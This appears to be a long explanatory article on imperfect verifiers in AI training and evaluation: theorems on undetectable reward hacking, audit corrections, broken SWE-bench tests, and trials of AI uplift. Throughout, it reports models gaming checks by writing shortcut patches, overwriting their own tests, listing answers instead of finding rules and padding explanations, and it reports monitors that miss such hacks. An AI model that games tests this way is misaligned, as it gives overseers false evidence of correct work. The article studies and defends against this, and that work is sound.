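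The same verdicts are consistent with several accounts of which patches are correct. Perhaps both accepted calendar patches are fine because the owners will retire the program before 2032. Perhaps the shortcut is an error. Or perhaps the shortcut is fine and the leap-year patch is the error, because it corrupts dates in old files that no test opens.

If we train the same model once under each account, with the same random choices, it receives the same bug report and writes the same patch both times. The tests return the same result, so the training algorithm makes the same update and the next step begins from the same model. None of these steps depends on whether the patch is correct, so the two runs' records are identical at every step, however long training continues.

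The paper derives three limits from this. One is on *detection*, which means telling whether any accepted patches are wrong. Any alarm that works from the record must go off equally often whether or not any are wrong. An alarm that catches gaming 90% of the time therefore also raises a false alarm 90% of the time when there is no gaming.

*Identification* means telling which accepted responses are wrong. Even a developer who knows that some are wrong cannot guarantee it. Any account of which responses are correct has an alternative that swaps the labels of all accepted responses, so a guess about one of them that is right under one account is wrong under the other. Under at least one of the two accounts, the chance of mislabelling a given accepted response is therefore at least 50%.

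A developer might settle for *selective control*, which means making accepted errors less likely without making correct responses less likely. This doesn't require finding every error. But the mirror image swaps g and h, so an update that makes accepted errors less likely under one account makes correct responses less likely under the other. No rule that uses only the record can guarantee selective control under both accounts.

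This limit applies to the KL penalty from the previous section. If the divergence from the starting policy is K, the probability of accepted errors can change by at most √(K/2), or 10 percentage points when K is 0.02. This bound is useful to a developer who knows that accepted errors were rare at the start. But the record can't establish that they were rare, and the penalty doesn't determine whether they become more or less common within that range.

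### What a programmer already knows

One objection is that the record contains the patches, so a programmer who reads the shortcut will see a special case for one date and conclude that it is probably wrong.

The programmer may well be right without contradicting the theorem, which rules out only a guarantee that holds under every account of correctness consistent with the verdicts. Someone who knows from outside the record that calendar programs should work in every leap year can discard the accounts in which the shortcut is correct. Moya and colleagues say that their results do not mean every monitor fails on every task, and that knowledge of what a task requires can remove the ambiguity.

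Many practical methods rely on this kind of knowledge. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) detects hidden reward hacking by measuring how much reasoning a model needs to pass the check, since a shortcut should take less reasoning than a real solution. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) corrects the training updates using estimates of how often the verifier wrongly accepts or rejects. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random verifier errors mainly slow learning, as long as the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection add up to less than 1.

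These methods are reliable only when their assumptions hold. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models on decimal arithmetic with a verifier that wrongly accepted any answer containing the word "python". The models learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and their accuracy fell to almost zero. A low error rate at the start of training did not prevent this, because the models learned to trigger the error. Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies in *Checking the Checkers* and concluded that researchers have tested most remedies against only one kind of verifier error.

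General knowledge may not be enough to detect gaming either. *BenchShield* (2026) reports a test in which a language model read the task description, an AI agent's visible actions and the official result, then judged whether the agent had engaged in reward hacking. It was right 36.4% of the time, worse than a coin toss. When the majority of three attempts decided the verdict, it missed 65% of the hacks and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the legitimate runs. A better model or prompt might do well on the same material, so this result isn't proof, but it is a reason not to assume that gaming will be obvious to anyone who reads the transcript.

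### The corrupted-reward problem

The argument from identical records predates language-model training. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes a household robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the maximum reading. That reading may be false, but as far as the robot can tell, it could be correct and the reward for baking cakes could be false.

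Their proof also compares two mirror-image worlds. In the first, each situation has a true reward between 0 and 1, and some corruption turns it into the reward the robot observes. In the second, each true reward r is replaced by 1 − r, and the corruption is adjusted so that the observed rewards stay the same. The robot behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per step, so the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. Therefore, if no form of corruption can be ruled out, every way of learning has a worst-case loss at least half that of the worst possible behaviour.

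Everitt and colleagues call this unsurprising, since unrestricted corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. The newer theorem is harder to dismiss this way because its verifier accepts every correct response and rejects every wrong one except the accepted errors. A pass therefore carries information, but it still doesn't show which of the accepted responses are correct.

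The 2017 paper also covers possible ways to resolve the problem, one of which is to assume that corruption is rare. If at most 0.1% of situations are corrupt and good ones are plentiful, then under some further simplifying conditions, an agent that picks at random from the high-scoring situations loses at most about 0.06 per step out of a possible 1. But rarity alone doesn't protect an agent that always chooses what looks best. Such an agent can end up close to the worst possible result even if it reasons correctly about possible corruption.

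The more general remedy is a second source of information. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the robot learns the reward for standing in the shower only while it is standing there, where its sensor fails. If it could ask someone in the kitchen about the shower, it could get information that the fault doesn't affect. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn the true reward for a situation if it can observe that reward from at least one place that the designers know to be reliable. It can also learn the true reward from more than 2k places if at most k are corrupt, because most of the observations are then correct, so three places are enough if at most one is corrupt.

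A second source helps only if its results can differ from those of the first. The calendar shortcut will pass the same tests again on another computer, but it would fail a test for 2032. *STAR-GRPO* (2026) similarly proves that, for numerical rewards, no detector can distinguish honest scores from inflated ones by the observed scores alone. It proposes also scoring a standardised version of each answer, which can reduce only those attacks that make the two scores differ.

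### How audits break the tie

An *audit* can be that second source. In the theorem, an audit reveals whether a response that the verifier accepted is correct. If a maintainer audits the shortcut and finds that it fails in 2032, that finding rules out every account of correctness in which the shortcut is fine.

The developer still has to use these labels in training. A simple approach is to update the parameters to make the audited errors less likely. This can also make sound patches less likely, because sound patches and shortcuts share parameters and may share much of their code. In one simulation, the update lowered the probability of both sound patches and shortcuts at first.

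*Projected audit correction* is designed to avoid that. It removes the part of the same push that lies along the direction of rising reward, so acceptance grows as fast as it would without the correction. Acceptance is the sum of correct responses and accepted errors, so if the correction lowers accepted errors, it must raise correct responses by the same amount. For example, suppose training raises acceptance by 1 percentage point per step, with errors accounting for 0.8 of that. If the correction makes errors fall by 0.5 points instead, correct responses must rise by 1.5.

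If ∇p is the direction that raises acceptance fastest and ∇h the direction that raises accepted errors fastest, the correction is

−λ P∇h,

where λ sets its strength and P removes the component along ∇p. Accepted errors fall and correct responses rise when

λ ‖P∇h‖² > ∇h · ∇p,

that is, when the correction outweighs the ordinary pull of the reward towards errors. If ∇h and ∇p point the same way, P∇h is zero and the correction has nothing to work with.

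The guarantee requires exact gradients and audits that cover every accepted error the model might produce. If the developer audits only a random quarter of accepted responses, they can still estimate ∇h by counting each error found four times. This estimate is correct on average, but the estimate from any single batch may point in the wrong direction.

### The digit-replacement test

To test whether this works with a language model, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a small model with about half a billion parameters. Each prompt gave six digits and a rule for replacing each digit with two others, so the correct answer had twelve digits. The verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the correct last two digits but a wrong beginning, so copying the hint produced a wrong answer that the verifier accepted.

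The model first learned from a mixture of correct, copied and rejected answers. It then went through 20 rounds of reinforcement learning, with 16 responses per round. The results below are averages over five runs, on combinations of rules and digits that did not appear in training.

| Training | Accepted | Correct | Accepted errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 69.5% | 30.5% | 39.1% |
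| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 99.4% | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted responses audited | 98.9% | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| Unprojected correction, all audited | 99.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| Unprojected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Someone looking only at acceptance could not have told the run that was 2% correct from the one that was 97% correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted responses instead of all of them reduced the number of audits per run from 293 to about 72 and lowered correctness by only two percentage points.

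The projection mattered less than the theory might suggest, and most of the benefit evidently came from having the audits. The simpler push ended up slightly ahead, but the projected version improved faster. After five rounds with full auditing, the projected version had reached 85.0% correctness on a small set of calibration prompts, compared with 65.6% for the simpler one.

### How far the results reach

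The experiment favoured auditing. The hint put the same shortcut in every prompt, and the model was already producing accepted errors 39% of the time, so the audits found many from the first round. If only one accepted response in 10,000 had been an error, 293 audits would have had about a 3% chance of finding any. The correction was also strong, since each corrective step was at least as long as the ordinary training step it modified. The test shows that audits can reverse a common and simple form of gaming in a small model, but not how well they would work against rare or varied shortcuts in a large one.

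The assumption that verifiers never reject correct work is false in practice. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of 226,000 rejected responses in which 38.5% were correct. The three limits still hold, because allowing more kinds of error only adds to the possible accounts of which work is correct. But the guarantee for the correction no longer fully holds. If the tests wrongly reject some good patches, training may reduce those patches faster than it increases good patches that pass, so total correctness can fall even as accepted errors become rarer.

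The theory also assumes a fixed verifier, but developers often add tests during training. A new test based on what the maintainers want adds outside information, much as an audit does, so the limits no longer apply in the same form. The guarantee for the correction doesn't cover a changing verifier either.

The audits must also be accurate. If the maintainer reads the shortcut and approves it without noticing that it covers only one year, the correction will not discourage it. Errors that the auditors and the tests both consistently miss remain uncorrected.

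Even perfect labels can fail if the developer uses them badly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) describes training runs in which a model could overwrite its own tests. The experimenters used ground-truth labels to discard every response that overwrote the test without otherwise solving the problem, but hacking still emerged in four of ten runs. The model kept learning to overwrite tests because the discarded responses carried no penalty, while responses that overwrote the test but also contained a correct solution still earned reward.

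## Tests, verifiers and formal proofs

An executable check replaces a judgement about quality with something a computer can run. For the calendar patch from the previous section, each test feeds in a date and compares the result with an expected value. The patch passes if every result matches and fails if even one doesn't, however good the rest of it is. SWE-bench Verified works this way, and OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) adds that the model never sees the tests.

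Checks on mathematical answers are similar. A program extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. Once written, the check takes very little compute to run again, so developers can use it to compute rewards for many thousands of responses.

### Accepting wrong work and rejecting right work

A test suite can be so thin that it accepts wrong work, so specific that it rejects correct work, or both. If the calendar tests include only one leap day, 29 February 2028, they pass the shortcut that handles only that date. Now suppose the programmer who originally fixed the bug moved the leap-year rule into a new function called is_leap_year and wrote a test that calls the function by name, although the bug report doesn't mention that name. A patch that corrects the rule in its original place will fail this test, even though the calendar now works.

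The effect on a benchmark score is simple to work out. Let t be the share of a model's patches that are correct, a the rate at which the tests accept wrong patches, and b the rate at which they reject correct ones. Then

pass rate = t(1 − b) + (1 − t)a.

With t = 60%, a = 15% and b = 10%, the pass rate is 54% + 6% = 60%. This matches the true rate, but one in ten of the passing patches is wrong. A weaker model with t = 20% would score 30%, and a stronger one with t = 90% would score 82.5%, so the tests would shrink the gap between them from 70 points to 52.5. In practice, a and b differ between tasks and between models, so a single pair of values can't be used to correct every score.

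Which error is more common depends on the kind of check. Rule-based answer checkers mostly err by rejecting correct answers, according to Gupta and Joshi. They cite an audit by Xin in which four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key but written differently. Software tests more often err by accepting incorrect programs. When Liu and colleagues expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, by a factor of 80, pass rates dropped by as much as 28.9%.

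### OpenAI's audits of SWE-bench

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 to get rid of bad tests. Three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems, and OpenAI kept 500. In the six months leading up to early 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the problems.

OpenAI picked the 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. In February 2026 it reported that at least 59.4% of them had serious flaws in the tests or the problem description. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required implementation details that a correct fix did not need. The tests for one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function called get_annotation, which the description never mentions. In another 18.8%, the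 tests covered behaviour that the description left out. One problem from the mathematics library SymPy came from a change that fixed three bugs, but the description covered only one, and models that fixed that bug failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that models often failed, and bad tests are one reason models fail. It amounts to 82 problems, about 16% of the 500. If those were the only flawed problems and nobody could pass them honestly, the highest honest score would be about 84%, not far above what the best models had already scored.

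GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems of this kind that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added it around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems, so this material was evidently in their training data. An over-specific test therefore favours a model that has memorised the original fix over one that works out a good fix itself.

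OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark, as the replacement. Top scores on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026 OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then examined the flagged tasks, ran their tests and reported to a researcher, who judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and their reviews identified 249 as broken, or 34.1% of the benchmark. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

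Because both reviews started from the filter's list, neither could find a broken task that the filter had missed. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, another person's audit of the full set, classed 15% to 24% of the tasks as unsolvable, a narrower category than broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark from its coding index a month earlier.

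A model can still pass a broken task. The leading model scored 80.3% even though 30% of the tasks were broken, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests that checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. The engineers named this as the most common problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the agents did so in 4.1%.

### Passing the tests and satisfying the maintainers

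Maintainers can show how much wrong work the tests let through. As the first section described, four of them would have turned down about half of the AI patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They also turned down a third of the human patches, so some rejections may reflect strict standards. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) tests this with a laxer criterion, counting a patch as successful if the maintainer considered it at least 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this criterion, but the models' scores were still roughly half of their test scores, so disputes over finishing touches can't explain most of the gap.

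METR also looked for the opposite error. Maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. OpenAI's 59.4% is much higher, but it comes from a very different sample, made up of problems that a strong model kept failing. METR's patches came from models of varying strength, which also fail problems with good tests. Even when a test was bad, the patch it rejected may have been wrong anyway.

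A maintainer's verdict is also a flawed measure. Unlike METR's reviewers, maintainers normally know who wrote a patch. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports a survey in which 86.2% of respondents were willing to accept a human's code cleanup without further explanation once it had passed automated checks, compared with 73.6% for an AI's. The difference was larger for documentation and added tests. Some of this caution may be justified, but it means that acceptance partly measures trust in the author.

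Projects accept other changes with hardly any review. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 1,105 fixes in which coding agents claimed to make a program faster. Projects merged 57% of them, usually quickly and without giving a reason. In 306 cases, the person running the agent also merged its work. They merged 209 of these within an hour, and 97% of those 209 have no human comment. When the researchers reran rejected fixes, most of the claimed improvements did not appear. Reviewers can't confirm a speed-up by reading code, so a test that times the program is better evidence here than a maintainer's approval.

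### How many tests accept a wrong patch

Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, measured wrong acceptance directly by having a language model try to write patches that would pass a task's tests without properly fixing the bug. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the original fix on several inputs to see whether the two behaved differently. When Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the patches, 22.4% of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified accepted a patch that behaved differently from the original fix. With the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure averaged 57.8%. The tests hadn't changed, so the rate depends on the model writing the patches as well as on the tests, and it will probably rise as models improve.

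A fix that behaves differently from the original is not always wrong, because a bug report may allow several behaviours. With the stronger model, only 21.8% of tasks showed a difference on an input that the report itself describes.

These patches also came from a model that had been told to game the tests. Models that are just trying to do the work seem to pass with wrong patches much less often. In DeepSWE, a newer coding benchmark, Rajan's attacks succeeded on 9 of 112 tasks, but a reviewing model found only 12 wrong patches among 1,344 that had passed on the public leaderboard. None of 61 attempts to game the graders for scientific tasks succeeded.

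Even so, wrong patches get into training. One public dataset contains 5,016 recorded attempts at coding tasks. Its makers kept these attempts because the patches passed the tests, and used them to train a coding agent. Rajan ran 873 attempts whose patches differed from the original fix. In 19.4% of them, the program gave a different answer on a case that the bug report describes, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be real errors. Other model reviews put the share between 6.4% and 10.5%, and no person checked the labels. In a second dataset, one accepted patch set a cookie for every subdomain of a website, although the option it handled is meant to prevent that.

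More tests would help if they were correct, but when Rajan had language models write tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests failed on the original fix. Those tests would have rejected correct patches instead of accepting wrong ones. Running each new test on a known good solution first catches this error, if such a solution exists. Larger repairs take more labour. Repairing or removing 480 of the 731 tasks for SWE-bench Pro V2 took 404 engineer-hours, about 50 minutes per task. Rajan then sampled 100 tasks from the new version and, for 23 of them, still found a wrong patch that passed.

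The *harness*, the program that runs the tests and records the score, can also be at fault, not just the tests. In April 2026, researchers at Berkeley reported that benchmark harnesses had given high scores to systems that solved no tasks.

### Random errors and errors a model can trigger

In training, it matters less how often a verifier errs than whether the model can bring the error about. The formula for the pass rate shows why random errors are fairly harmless. A correct response earns an average reward of 1 − b and a wrong one earns a. Reinforcement learning usually compares responses to the same prompt, so only the difference between the two counts, which is

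1 − a − b.

With a = 15% and b = 10%, correct responses still score 0.75 higher on average than incorrect ones, compared with 1 under a perfect verifier. Learning therefore slows but continues in the same direction as long as a + b is below 1, the condition given in the previous section.

Gupta and Joshi report experiments that roughly agree with the formula. Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of questions while training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on mathematics. Its accuracy on a standard test rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without reversed rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size, collapsed when they reversed only 30%, although the formula predicts only slower learning. Studies also disagree on which kind of random error does more harm. Rad and colleagues found wrong acceptances worse in programming, whereas Mitsuhashi and colleagues found wrong rejections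 worse in arithmetic word problems.

The calculation no longer applies once errors depend on what the model writes. Besides the "python" verifier from the previous section, which ruined the model, Egashira and colleagues tried one that accepted answers opening with "Certainly". Accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because it brought too little reward for training to reinforce it. Wrong rejections can also shape behaviour. When a checker rejected answers in English, the model learned to answer in Chinese.

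Some systematic errors stay harmless because the model learns no general way to exploit them. Zhang trained a model on short programming problems with leaky tests. The training reward was 8.4 percentage points too high, but accuracy on separate problems differed by only 0.2 points from training with repaired tests, and over 800 steps the model did not shift towards exploiting the leaks. A leak in one problem's tests may be useless for the next problem, whereas "python" worked everywhere. A stronger model might find a pattern that this one missed. The evidence is also narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that Gupta and Joshi count as having trained a model used one from the Qwen family.

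### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies an error that models discovered for themselves. Each task describes several trains, their cars, and whether each train goes east or west. The model must write a short logical rule that separates the eastbound trains from the westbound ones, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". Many differently worded rules are equally good, so the verifier applies the model's rule to the trains and checks that it gives each one the right direction, rather than comparing the answer with a key.

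A model can satisfy this verifier without finding any rule by writing that train 0 goes east, train 3 goes east, and so on. Every direction is right, but the list can't be used to predict the direction of a new train. Some models disguised the list as a rule, for example that a train goes east if it has any of several cars identified by number.

To detect this, Helff and colleagues give every train and car a new name, keep the colours and other properties, and test the same answer again. An answer that states a rule about red cars still works, but one that lists names fails. Like the test for 2032 on the calendar patch, the renamed task provides a second source of information that can contradict the first.

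In 1,000 tasks, GPT-5 gave 4 answers that passed the first check and failed the second. GPT-5 nano, a much smaller model, gave 368, half of them on the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini gave none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and over 80 at the highest. Models not trained against verifiers, such as GPT-4o, gave none, even on hard tasks that they mostly failed. However, companies don't publish how they train their closed models, so Helff and colleagues had to presume which of these models had been trained against verifiers.

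A training experiment gives firmer evidence of the cause. The team trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on these tasks, changing only the verifier. With the original verifier, the reward for passing and the reward the model would have earned on the renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The reward for passing then kept rising while the other levelled off, and by step 500 they differed by about 3.5 points out of 10. No gap appeared when the training reward came from the renamed tasks.

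The result comes from one kind of puzzle and a fairly small model. The remedy also depended on someone recognising the loophole and finding that honest answers, unlike lists, don't depend on the names used. Many tasks have no similar property that separates honest answers from gamed ones.

### Seven degraded copies of an exact verifier

Helff and colleagues compared two verifiers, but neither was certain to be right about every answer. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task for which a computer can work out the true score exactly. The task concerns access rules like those that decide whether an AI agent may use a tool. A rule set allows or blocks a request based on ten features, such as the tool, the destination and the user's role. These features have only 124,416 possible combinations, so a computer can check them all.

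The model has to explain a decision by citing the features responsible. A set of features is a *minimal sufficient reason* if it settles the decision whatever the other features are, and if dropping any one of them would leave the decision open. The true score combines precision P, the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, with recall R, the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation cites:

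F₁ = 2PR / (P + R),

with deductions for excessive length or for naming the wrong decision. Suppose the only minimal reason consists of three features. An explanation that cites exactly those three scores 1. One that cites eight features, including the three, has R = 1 but P = 3/8, and scores about 0.55.

The team then built seven kinds of verifier, each with one realistic defect, and trained a 4-billion-parameter model against each for 150 steps. During training, the exact verifier recorded the model's true score. The model started at 0.731, and the table gives its true score on unfamiliar rule sets after training. Where the table shows two figures, they come from two separate runs.

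| Verifier used in training | True score afterwards |
|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Checks only that the cited features settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks recall but not precision | 0.692 |
| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.714 |
| Misreads each feature 5% of the time | 0.821 |
| Misreads each feature 15% of the time | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Misreads each feature 30% of the time | 0.641 |
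| Cannot tell some related features apart | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Uses an outdated set of rules | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Uses a language model to read the explanation | 0.865 |

The verifiers in the second and third rows of the table give scores that are too high because they deduct nothing for irrelevant features. The model learned to pad its explanations, citing seven or eight features, up from five or six at the start. In the first run with padding, the faulty verifier gave a score of 0.940 on the unfamiliar rule sets, while the true score was 0.667.

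Heavy random misreading lowered the true score about as much as the over-generous verifiers did. But the noisy verifier's own score was also low, at 0.456 in the 30% run, so a developer would have known that something was wrong. The over-generous verifiers gave nearly perfect scores despite the same loss.

The verifier that checked only the decision failed in another way. The model almost always named the right decision, so all its responses to a prompt earned the same reward, and it learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. The verifiers with outdated rules or blurred features did little harm because they still mostly ranked better explanations above worse ones.

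Arunkumar and colleagues tried to turn this into a forecast. Let s be the chance that a verifier ranks the worse of two explanations higher, and u the share of training steps in which the model learns anything. The loss of true score was then roughly

β × s × u,

where β was 1.81 for over-generous verifiers and 0.77 for over-strict ones. A developer can measure s before training and estimate u from a short trial run.

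The team could not reproduce the original figures when it repeated the work with different software, hardware and models. In ten runs, the loss from the verifier that checked only whether the features settled the decision was between 0.017 and 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally, and the team could not explain the difference. The loss was still positive in all ten runs and clearly larger than chance in seven. Over-generous verifiers again did more damage for a given amount of misranking, but the estimated ratio of 3.2 has an interval from 1.0 to 10.5. The direction of the effect is fairly well supported for small models on this task, but its size is unknown.

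Arunkumar and colleagues recommend making a verifier too strict rather than too lenient if it can't be exact. This suits training better than evaluation, where OpenAI's audits found that over-strict tests hid what models could do. Arunkumar and colleagues also recommend measuring a verifier's faults before training begins. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) proposes doing this by *fuzzing*, a software testing technique in which a program generates many odd inputs to see what breaks. Here the inputs are bad answers, and any that the verifier accepts reveal a bug that the developer can fix before a model learns to exploit it.

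### What a formal proof guarantees

A test checks particular inputs, while a proof can cover every possible input. Lean is a *proof assistant*, a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel verifies every step. If it accepts a proof, the theorem follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in use, barring a bug in the kernel. This holds regardless of who wrote the proof, how long it is or whether anyone understands it.

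For the calendar program, someone could state in Lean that the program accepts 29 February in every leap year and rejects it in every other year. The shortcut for 2028 could pass the thin test suite, but it would have no valid proof because the statement also covers 2032.

The kernel cannot check whether the statement means what its author intended. Suppose the author defines a leap year as any year divisible by 4. A program that follows this definition will have a valid proof, but it will accept 29 February 2100, a date that doesn't exist, because most century years are not leap years. A statement can also be empty. Any theorem about all whole numbers above 5 and below 3 is easy to prove, since there are no such numbers. Other problems come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 equals 0, and a formula copied from a textbook may change meaning.

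In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) ran automatic checks on five widely used collections of Lean problems and got 4,833 findings. A finding is not necessarily a serious fault, but for 398 of them a computer could certify the problem. Some theorems were false, some were empty, and some relied on contradictory axioms, from which one can prove anything. They also found statements with missing conditions and mistranslated or simplified problems. On corrected problems, some reported scores turned out to have been too high and others too low, since empty theorems are trivial to prove and nobody can prove a false one.

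The risk grows when a model translates the problem into a formal statement as well as proving it. Gupta and Joshi cite a system by Chen and colleagues that turns a model's answer into a formal statement and accepts the answer if it finds a proof. About 84.5% of the answers it accepted were correct. The proofs were valid, so the errors presumably entered in translation. If a developer rewards a model for each theorem it proves and lets it write the statements, the model gets as much reward for easy or empty statements as for faithful ones. Having someone else write the statements beforehand prevents this.

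OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts in October 2026 shows how much checking a proof assistant can save. Only some of the manuscripts are formalised, and for those a mathematician can rely on Lean to check the argument and read just the final statement and the definitions it depends on. This is quick for a well-known conjecture that others have already stated in Lean, but slower for a result that rests on dozens of new definitions, any of which may be slightly wrong. For the other manuscripts, someone has to follow the whole argument, and persuasive writing by a model can make a gap harder to notice.

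## Randomised trials, laboratory work and field outcomes

A proof assistant can check whether a theorem follows from its axioms, but no program can work out whether a chatbot would help a beginner grow living cells, or how much time it would save a programmer. Those answers depend on what people and materials do. Experts can make predictions, but Si and colleagues found that ratings of research ideas made before the ideas were tried poorly predicted how they turned out. Without a well-tested way to predict an AI system's effect on something outside the computer, it is hard to avoid running an experiment.

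### Why chance should decide who gets the AI

Comparing people who use AI with people who don't can give the wrong estimate of AI's effect, because the users chose to use it. Suppose programmers who use AI take four hours on a typical task and other programmers take five, so AI appears to save an hour. If the users are better programmers who would have needed only three and a half hours without AI, it has slowed them down by half an hour.

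For each person, let Y₁ be the outcome with AI and Y₀ the outcome without it. The effect of AI on that person is Y₁ − Y₀. Nobody can observe this difference, because each person either had AI or didn't. A comparison of users with non-users gives

(average effect on users) + (users' average Y₀ − non-users' average Y₀).

In the example this is 0.5 + (3.5 − 5), or −1 hour. The second term is the bias from people's choices. In a *randomised controlled trial*, something like a coin flip decides who gets AI, and the others form the *control group*. On average the two groups would have done equally well without AI, so the second term averages zero. Researchers express the uncertainty from remaining chance differences as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated to contain the true effect in 95% of repeated trials.

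Researchers judge a trial by its *endpoint*, an outcome they should choose before they see any results. Someone who tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Many researchers therefore *preregister* a trial, which means filing its design and endpoint with a public registry before the trial starts.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

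Language models do well on written biology tests, and some researchers fear the models could help untrained people make dangerous viruses. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with harmless materials. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests.

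The participants worked alone for eight weeks, in 39 sessions of four hours. Their five tasks modelled the steps for building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The endpoint was completion of three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Instruments such as a cell counter and a DNA sequencer supplied most of the measurements. Participants labelled their samples with secret codes and couriers delivered them in mixed batches, so the staff who assessed them did not know which group each sample came from. This practice, called *blinding*, stops assessors from favouring one group, even unconsciously.

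Four of the 77 people with language models completed the core tasks (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The models may have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it to about a quarter, so this result doesn't prove that they made no difference.

The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. To have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from p to q, using the kind of test that Hong and colleagues first planned, each group needs roughly

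8.57 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

people. The team expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the language-model group to succeed. The formula then gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they aimed for. To detect a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2%, they would have needed about 350 per group.

The other results are weak evidence of a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with language models and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. The difference is significant among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, but excluding the others partly undoes the randomisation, since AI may have influenced who stayed. After seeing the data, the team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a 95% range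 from 0.74 to 2.62. For these models and users, a very large average benefit therefore looks unlikely, but a moderate one is quite possible.

### Donations after a conversation

Researchers usually measure persuasion by asking people how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. But people can change their rating without being willing to act on their new view. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured persuasion with ratings in three experiments and with real money in a fourth.

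In the fourth, 2,888 people recruited online had a typed conversation. Of these, 1,528 talked with Claude Opus 4.6, and 1,019 talked with one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised over £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. The remaining 341, the control group, chatted about something unrelated. Afterwards, everyone could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

People who talked to the AI gave 21.3 pence more on average than the control group (interval 16.6 to 26.0), and those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more (interval 1.5 to 11.6). The 14.7 pence difference between the AI and the canvassers (interval 11.3 to 18.1) is very unlikely to be due to chance. The claim that the AI was more than three times as effective is less certain, because that ratio depends on the canvassers' effect, which could be anywhere from tiny to more than half the AI's.

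The experiment also helped to explain the AI's advantage. In one of the studies that used ratings, the AI wrote 294 words per message and replied almost instantly, while champion debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points on a 100-point scale to zero (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

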